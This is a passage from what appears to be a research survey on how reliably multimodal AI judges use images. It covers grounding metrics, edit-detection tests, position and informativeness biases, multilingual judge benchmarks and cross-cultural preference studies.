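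The team also ran the five open judges without images, and one reached a GEDR of 0.64 on ScienceQA. Only two of the six false alarms have a higher GEDR. One is Claude on HallusionBench, with a GEDR of 0.71 and a VGS of 0.19. That VGS is reliably above zero, so it was already evidence that Claude made some use of the image.

The other is Llama on ScienceQA, with a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0.00. Each item shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for its capital. Llama scored the true solution higher on all 22 maps. Even a judge that could score the true solution higher 64% of the time without the map would do so on all 22 only about once in 18,000 attempts. This small sample is therefore enough to show that Llama used the maps.

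Llama may have noticed the edits, although the formula gives it a missed-edit rate of 100%. To compute VGS, the team turned each score into a verdict with a fixed cut-off. When the map changed, Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10, but its scores rarely crossed the cut-off. Its verdicts also stayed the same when the map was blank or came from another question.

Llama would be useful for picking the better of two solutions to these questions, so the low VGS would be a false alarm for that use. If Llama were used as a filter with that cut-off, a VGS of zero would be a fair warning, because Llama would let false solutions through whatever the map showed.

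The wording of an answer can also move it across a cut-off. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 judges accept or reject the same answers about images with and without explanations. Adding a plain justification reduced the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones. The judges became more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Since the solutions in the VGS test include written reasoning, a judge could score low because the reasoning makes it accept nearly everything.

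### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for missed edits depends on three assumptions:

- **The verdict depends on the image only through whether one detail matches the text.** On MathVista, three of four open judges gave correct solutions ending in "yes" about 7 to 9 points out of 10, and equally correct ones ending in "no" only 3 to 5. Their scores therefore depended on the wording too. The judge must also respond consistently to the same input. The open judges ran with settings that make this likely, but the team didn't fix the randomness of the commercial ones and ran no condition twice.
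- **Without the image, the true and false solutions are equally plausible.** A judge that knows the Adidas logo could reject "four stripes" without looking, which would raise GEDR but not VGS. Something similar happened in early versions of the ScienceQA test. The question named the highlighted state, and the false capital usually wasn't among the answer options. Fixing this cut the set from 48 maps to 22.
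- **A judge that misreads the original never mistakes it for the edited version.** This fails on HallusionBench and MathVista, where the detail has only two possible values, so every misreading lands on the other one.

The last failure can make the formula report missed edits where there are none. Suppose a judge reads a yes-or-no detail correctly 80% of the time both before and after the edit, and its mistakes are independent. Its reading changes if it is right both times (64%) or wrong both times (4%), so 68% of its verdicts change. GEDR is 80%, and the formula reports 12% missed edits, although the edited images are no harder to read.

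ChartQA is therefore the only large data set on which the last assumption is reasonable. Where that assumption fails, GEDR remains valid evidence that a judge uses the image, so Claude's result on HallusionBench still counts.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether judges follow large edits more often than small ones. They changed the bars in ChartQA charts by different amounts, producing 511 edited charts. Three of four open judges didn't follow larger changes more often, and the fourth followed them only slightly more often. This result doesn't support the idea that judges miss edits because the changes are too subtle, though size isn't the only thing that makes an edit visible.

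The audit is also limited because its only trained reward model, VisualPRM, scores the steps of a solution. It remains unknown how well scalar reward models such as DT2IT-MRM would follow an edit.

### Accuracy and grounding are separate

No level of benchmark accuracy guarantees that a judge uses the image. The program that always picks the more informative answer gets 68% of MLLM-as-a-Judge right but would have a VGS of 0, because no edit to the image changes its choice. A high VGS doesn't guarantee correct verdicts either. A judge that always gives the opposite of the correct verdict has an accuracy of 0% and a VGS of 1, because every edit changes its verdict.

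A good score on either of the team's measures also doesn't guarantee better choices. Eight of the judges each picked the best of several solutions to ChartQA questions. VisualPRM picked one with an error 42% of the time, although it had the second-highest average VGS in the audit. Claude did so only 11% of the time, although its VGS on ChartQA was 0.04 and its GEDR 0.21. Across the judges, higher GEDR was associated with more wrong choices on ChartQA and fewer on ScienceQA, but neither relationship was statistically significant.

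When Zou and colleagues removed the image, the judges' accuracy changed only slightly. Verdicts that change in opposite directions offset each other in that measure, which also can't show whether the judges could have spotted a false detail in a fairer comparison.

Counting the verdicts that change when the image is blank doesn't answer this question either. Across Khanbayov and Kurban's nine judges, this count correlated with VGS at only 0.54, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the extreme case among the commercial judges. It changed 90% of its verdicts when the image was blank but only 33% when the image was swapped for another from the same data set.

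The model doesn't show this pattern in every test, though. In the *MM-JudgeBias* tests by Lee and colleagues, the same Claude model, with reasoning, lowered its scores by 56% of the possible amount for a black image and by 91% for an unrelated one. LLaVA-Critic 7B's scores also fell less for the black image (24%) than for the unrelated one (45%). These tests used different questions and measured how far scores fell instead of how many verdicts crossed a cut-off. Either difference could explain why Claude's results differ.

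Removing the image can still correctly show whether a model uses it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where objects are, with no judging involved. When a grey rectangle replaced the picture, accuracy on horizontal position fell from 82% to 49%, which is chance level, while accuracy on vertical position stayed at about 59%. The model evidently used the image to judge horizontal position but not vertical position. Black, noisy and scrambled images led to the same conclusion, as did real pictures of something else.

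## What happens when the input combines an image and another language?

A photo shows a dog on an orange leash next to a wooden bench. One answer describes the scene correctly, and another adds that the bench has the inscription "WATSON BOWL", which isn't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the two answers in English and rejected the second because of the invented inscription. When it judged French translations of the same answers, it preferred the second as more detailed and cited the inscription as a correct observation.

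*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce MM-JudgeBench, a test of 22 vision-language judges in 25 languages. The French verdict looks like informativeness bias, but it doesn't show that the judge is worse in French. On all the translated VL-RewardBench pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 41.7% in French and 40.2% in English. The best commercial judge and the best open one each lost less than a point on average outside English, though the open one lost almost 8 points in Kazakh. No published study appears to have tested whether judges rely less on the image when they compare answers in languages other than English.

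### Translating VL-RewardBench

MM-JudgeBench has over 60,000 pairs. About 31,000 are VL-RewardBench's 1,250 pairs in English and 24 other languages, and the rest are about charts. The languages are those of the translated RewardBench plus Bengali and Kazakh. Gemini 3 Pro translated the question and both answers but not the images, so any text in them stays in its original language.

Most of the quality checks relied on translating the text back into English. A reviewer graded about 200 such examples and found 0.5% of them bad. However, back-translation can hide unnatural wording. Only the Bengali translations were checked directly by a native speaker, who found no bad ones among 300.

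The table shows pairwise accuracy on the VL-RewardBench pairs for ten of the judges.

| Judge | English | Average, 25 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.6 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
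| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 50.1 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.2 | 40.8 | 37.9 |

GPT-5 got between 80.6% and 82.5% of pairs right in every language. Qwen3-VL-32B was the best open judge. Without Kazakh, the only language in the set that the team classes as low-resource, its average would be 69.1%, only half a point below its English score. GPT-5 got 80.6% of the same Kazakh pairs right, so Qwen's drop there is probably due mostly to its own weakness.

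Language doesn't explain LLaVA-Critic's low score. It scored about as low in English as on average, and its best language was Kazakh, while its worst was Spanish, at 44.1%.

These numbers are useful for comparing judges within this test, but not for comparing them with scores from elsewhere. In the *DT2IT-MRM* tests, the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 70.2% on the English VL-RewardBench, 11 points below GPT-5 here. The prompt and how results are counted can evidently matter more than the language.

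Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a judge changes its verdict between languages, as Gemini did with the dog. The language Gemini reasoned in may be part of the cause. The published prompt doesn't specify a language for the reasoning, and Gemini explained its French verdict in French. Anugraha and colleagues found that a text judge lost almost 6 points when both its instructions and its reasoning were in the language of the answers.

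### What a score below 50% means

A judge can score below 50% on this test and still do better than guessing. The judge has to reply in JSON, a structured text format, and the team counted a reply as wrong if their software couldn't find a verdict in it. LLaVA-Critic followed the format in only 69.3% of its replies. If the software could read only those, guessing at random in them would give a score of about 35%, and LLaVA-Critic's score of 49.5% would mean it was right in 71% of them.

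That estimate is probably too high. In VL-RewardBench's own English test, which left out unreadable replies, LLaVA-Critic scored only 47.4% when it compared answers directly. The software may well have found verdicts in many of the badly formatted replies. Formatting also can't explain the low scores of other judges, such as Gemma 3 12B, which followed the format 99.8% of the time and scored 42.0%.

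A better explanation for Gemma 3 27B's low score is that VL-RewardBench was filtered for pairs that small models got wrong. Laskar and colleagues also translated Multimodal RewardBench, which doesn't use that filter, and Gemma averaged 61.9% on it, compared with 45.0% on the VL-RewardBench pairs.

The filter may also hide some of the loss from translation. A judge that scores close to 50% in English is already near chance, so its accuracy can't fall much further. The small models made their mistakes on English text, and the answers that misled them may be less misleading in Greek or Kazakh. On the translated Multimodal RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 63.2% in English to 52.1% in Kazakh, and InternVL3.5-8B fell from 64.3% to 49.5%. On the VL-RewardBench pairs, the same two judges lost only 4.4 and 1.2 points. The two sets contain different tasks, so the filter may not be the only reason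 for this difference, but the small losses on VL-RewardBench are not good evidence that a small judge will work almost as well in Kazakh as in English.

### Charts with GPT-5's labels

The other 30,000 pairs come from OpenCQA, which contains open-ended questions about charts. Two older commercial models, Gemini 1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the answers. OpenCQA has no preference labels, so the team had GPT-5 choose the better answer and then tested only the 15 open judges. In 93.5% of a 300-pair sample, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the judges' scores still measure agreement with GPT-5.

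Qwen3-VL-32B led again with an average of 67.4%, scoring 70.9% in English and 64.7% in Kazakh. InternVL3.5-14B followed at 66.3%, with 71.1% in English and 63.4% in Kazakh. English was the best language for 13 of the 15 judges and Kazakh the worst for 10, so the advantage for English was clearer than on the VL-RewardBench pairs. One possible reason is that the charts' labels aren't translated, so a judge has to match a Kazakh answer to English words in the picture.

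It's unclear how much these pairs test chart reading. In the published example, the question is what Americans think about debris in space. One answer summarizes the chart's figures on debris, and the other gives a figure about confidence in basic research. A judge could choose correctly without the chart, because only one answer addresses the question.

### Position bias and written reasons

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the team measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B had almost the same accuracy on the VL-RewardBench pairs, but the first had a position bias of 2.5 points and the second 36.4. The largest bias was 55.9 points, for InternVL3.5-2B, which averaged 53.6% accuracy but scored roughly 82% in one order and 26% in the other.

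Position bias was stronger outside English in all three open model families compared. It rose from 15.8 to 31.2 points for InternVL3.5, from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma 3 and from 11.0 to 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. A judge's average accuracy can thus stay nearly the same in another language while its verdicts depend more on the order of the answers.

On the chart pairs, no judge's accuracy differed by more than 6.2 points between the two orders. This doesn't prove that the judges were less biased there, because a judge that always picks the first answer would score 50% in both orders if the better answer came first in half of the pairs. Counting how often each judge picks the first answer would reveal this bias.

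Asking for reasons helped somewhat. Accuracy fell by 2.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B when the models gave only a verdict, which Laskar and colleagues take as support for having judges explain their verdicts. But the required format puts the winner before the reasoning, as in LLaVA-Critic's pairwise training examples, so the gain must come from some effect of the prompt other than reasoning before the verdict. Putting the reasoning first might help more.

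### How much depends on the translator?

The team retranslated the VL-RewardBench pairs with two weaker models and retested the Qwen3-VL judges to check whether their results depend on Gemini 3 Pro's translations.

| Translator | Translation quality score (CometKiwi) | Qwen3-VL-32B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 58.1% |

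The judges' ranking stayed the same with all three translators, and the team concludes that the differences between languages reflect the judges rather than the translations. The ranking can't show this, because it compares judges rather than languages. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 10.7 points lower with the worst translator than with the best, a larger drop than the 7.6 points it lost between English and Kazakh. A translator that is only slightly worse in Kazakh than in French could therefore cause part of the Kazakh drop. GPT-5's steady score limits how large that part can be, but a strong judge may handle clumsy Kazakh that leads a weaker one to make errors.

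The translator mattered more here than in the text-only tests, where Gureja and colleagues found a difference of 1 to 3 points between Google Translate and an open translation model. Translation errors may affect pairs about images more because the answers in many of these pairs differ in one visual detail, and a mistranslated colour or object can make a true answer false.

Good machine translation may also make the test too easy. Du and colleagues found that models did better on questions translated by a language model than on the same questions translated by people. The 68.8% may therefore overstate how well Qwen3-VL-32B would judge answers written by Kazakh or Bengali speakers.

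### Training on translated image pairs

The translated Multimodal RewardBench is also meant as training data. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on it for two passes, using only the verdicts. The trained judge scored about 72% on the VL-RewardBench pairs, 14 points higher than the original model when the original gave only a verdict and 10 points higher than when it also gave reasons. This is above the 32B model without fine-tuning and just below GPT-5 Nano's 73.2%.

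This is a large gain for a small judge, but the translations may have contributed little to it. The training set's more than 100,000 examples are versions of fewer than 5,000 original pairs. The team reports no run on the English pairs alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the other languages and how much from practice at judging. For text, Hong and colleagues found that a 7B reward model did almost equally well with English pairs and translated ones.

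The test also leaves out scalar reward models. All 22 judges write their verdicts as text, and LLaVA-Critic is the only one trained specifically to judge. In 2024, scalar models lost more accuracy on translated text than other types of model did. Nobody seems to have published scores for DT2IT-MRM or Skywork-VL Reward in other languages, although outsiders can download Skywork's weights and run the test.

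### Captions that only the image can settle

MM-JudgeBench can't show whether a judge uses the picture, because Laskar and colleagues never removed or changed one. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) comes closer with a test of captions, starting with 953 photos in which software has replaced one object. In one original photo, a man feeds an elephant over a fence, and in the edited copy he feeds a giraffe. The two captions differ only in the name of the animal. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages.

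Each example has two images and two captions. A model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, with the options shown in both orders. An example counts as correct only if all eight choices are right. No model can pass by reading the text alone, since each caption is right for one of the two images.

Qwen3-VL-8B passed 72.3% of the examples in English, 67.2% on average and 50.4% in Azerbaijani, which has the least text on the web of the 14 languages. The drop in Azerbaijani is far larger than the same model's loss in Kazakh on MM-JudgeBench, and much of the difference comes from the strict scoring, which requires all eight choices to be right. If the choices were independent, a fall in accuracy from 96% to 92% on each one would lower the pass rate from about 72% to about 51%.

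Manea and colleagues also paired a correct caption in another language with an English caption that named the wrong object. Most models tended to choose the English caption. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English and Qwen3-VL the weakest. The team acknowledges that giving the instructions in English may have increased the effect. A judge with this preference would be a poor choice for comparing answers in different languages, such as a Romanian reply and an English reply to the same Romanian question.

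These were general-purpose models matching captions, not judges comparing full answers. The results show what the models can do in other languages when they have to use the image, but not what a judge does when it can also go by other features of a longer answer, such as its level of detail.

### Judging without the image in Japanese and Korean

Two studies removed the image from the judges' input in languages other than English, but neither used preference pairs. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 Japanese answers to risky prompts, such as a photo of a banknote with a message saying the user will print a million of them. Two native speakers rated how safe each answer was. Two judges then rated the same answers with and without the image, and with and without a reference answer. The scores are macro-F1 for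 separating safe answers from unsafe ones.

| Judge | Reference answer | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Noe and colleagues report that judges did better with the image in every setting, but GPT-4o scored the same with and without it when given a reference. Judging by the human ratings, only about 40 of the answers were unsafe, so the differences amount to a few answers. The image should also make little difference, because a judge without it can learn what is in the photo from an answer that warns against counterfeiting. The team didn't repeat the comparison in English, so the results can't show whether judges use images less in Japanese.

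In Korean, judges graded slightly less accurately when they were given the image. *KOFFVQA* (Kim and Jung, 2025) contains 275 questions about images, some of them about Korean culture or Korean text in the picture. The judge receives a list of grading criteria with each answer, such as four points for stating that the middle door is blue. GPT-4o graded 95.8% of the answers correctly without the image and 92.9% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 93.0% to 91.8%. In one case, GPT-4o mistook the blue door for green and took points away from a correct answer.

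The criteria already contain the correct answer, so a judge here doesn't need the image, and the result doesn't mean that judges ignore images in Korean. If anything, GPT-4o used the image, and misread it, when it was instructed to use only the criteria.

Other studies have removed the image from the input, but for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) did this in Polish and *IndicVisionBench* (2025) in English and ten Indian languages. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025), models had to identify a tweet's position on a subject. The image generally helped Qwen2 and Ovis more in other languages than in English, but it helped Llama's vision model more in English. A judge that understands the text poorly could likewise rely more on the image, or it could rely on cues such as length. Finding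 out would require testing judges on preference pairs in several languages, with and without the images.

### Images and preferences from other cultures

MM-JudgeBench keeps the original photos, so a question in Japanese doesn't come with a picture from Japan. Noe and colleagues found that where an image comes from can matter for models that answer questions. When they replaced the original image with a Japanese equivalent in 37 of their prompts, the share of good, usable answers fell from 54.3% to 32.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 40.0% to 5.4% for InternVL3, though the models mostly recognized the Japanese images about as well as the originals. They didn't test judges on the Japanese images separately.

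MM-JudgeBench also uses the same preference labels in all languages. That suits errors such as an invented inscription, which is wrong everywhere, but people in different countries may disagree about what they like. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 626 AI-generated images, half of American subjects and half of Chinese ones. Five American and five Chinese raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on a question of taste. For example, food from a convenience store suggests poor quality to many Americans but a fresh meal to many people in China. Raters within each group mostly agreed, but the two groups' average scores had a correlation of −0.12.

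Six vision-language judges then rated the same images. On Chinese subjects, their scores differed by an average of 0.94 points from the Chinese raters' and 1.83 from the Americans'. On American subjects, the differences were more even, at 1.10 and 0.87 respectively. The judges may have come closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese subjects without understanding Chinese taste. They gave scores of 1 or 2 only 6 to 16% of the time, so they tended to agree with whichever group was more generous, which was usually the Chinese group on the disputed Chinese images.

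Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made little difference. Telling the judge to answer as an American helped more, but even the best combination of judge and prompt was off by 1.26 points from the American raters on Chinese subjects. The study has only ten raters, all familiar with both cultures, and the judges scored single images instead of choosing between answers. It still shows why one accuracy figure for "human preference" can mislead, since a judge can't agree with both groups when they disagree.

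*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) asked people from ten countries to rate AI-generated pictures of local customs, such as a Hindu wedding that should include a sacred fire. Automatic measures, including vision-language judges, matched these ratings poorly. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because agreement among the raters was low (0.36 for the overall score, where 1 is perfect). *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) has five judges and representatives of five African communities score the same illustrated stories. In both studies, the pictures are part of what the judge evaluates, whereas a judge of chatbot answers receives the picture as part of the question.

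No published test of judges appears to combine local images, questions written by local speakers and human-labelled preference pairs. *VisionArena* (2024) contains some suitable material. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues collected 30,000 conversations in 90 languages in which users uploaded an image and voted on two chatbots' answers, but they used the votes to rank chatbots, not to test judges. Length influenced the votes more than any other style feature they measured, so a judge could match many of the votes by picking the longer answer. A test built from these votes would need a run without the images to detect that.
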